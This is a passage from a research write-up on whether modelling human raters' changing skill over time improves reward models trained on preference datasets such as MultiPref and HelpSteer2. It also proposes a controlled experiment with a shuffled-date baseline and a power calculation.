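No public preference dataset seems to contain all of these records. MultiPref identifies its raters, but HelpSteer2 doesn't, and neither do the two datasets in Cao and colleagues' other tests, which earlier researchers generated using prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Timestamps are more common, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that detailed logs of which tasks went to whom are often missing. Some datasets in other fields have more complete records. According to Mou and colleagues, the original records of the photograph-sorting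 dataset CIFAR-10H contain each person's answers in order, along with response times.

Even if its votes were dated, MultiPref would be a weak test of gradual change. It has 41,844 votes, or about 184 per rater. If skill typically changes by 0.1 over 1,000 votes, 184 votes are too few for a moving window to estimate it better than a plain average, even if every right answer were known.

### An experiment that nobody has published

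No published study appears to have weighted votes by each rater's skill when the vote was cast and then measured the effect on a reward model or a language model. Mou and colleagues' system for deferring to experts is probably the closest test of changing skill, but it classifies images and text and doesn't train on preferences.

A direct test could use six months of votes from a few hundred raters, with all the records listed above. Experts not involved in the campaign would judge a random sample of each month's comparisons, following the guidelines in force at the time. The researchers would use these answers only to score the finished models.

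They would then train the same reward model in four ways, using

1. majority labels
2. a fixed skill for each rater
3. a skill for each rater that changes over time
4. the same changing-skill model, fitted after shuffling the dates of each rater's votes.

The version with shuffled dates is as flexible as the one with true dates but has no real information about time. If it does just as well, any gain over fixed skill must come from something other than tracking changes in skill. Each version would need several random seeds, since chance differences between runs could easily be as large as the effect.

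If two reward models disagree on 6% of comparisons, the test set would need about 4,700 expert answers to detect a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy with 80% power, and about 1,200 to detect a two-point difference. An easier first step would be to take real votes, reverse some of them to imitate raters who tire or recover on known dates, and check whether the changing weights correct for the reversals. This would show whether the method can work, but only the full experiment could show whether real raters' skill changes enough to make it worthwhile.
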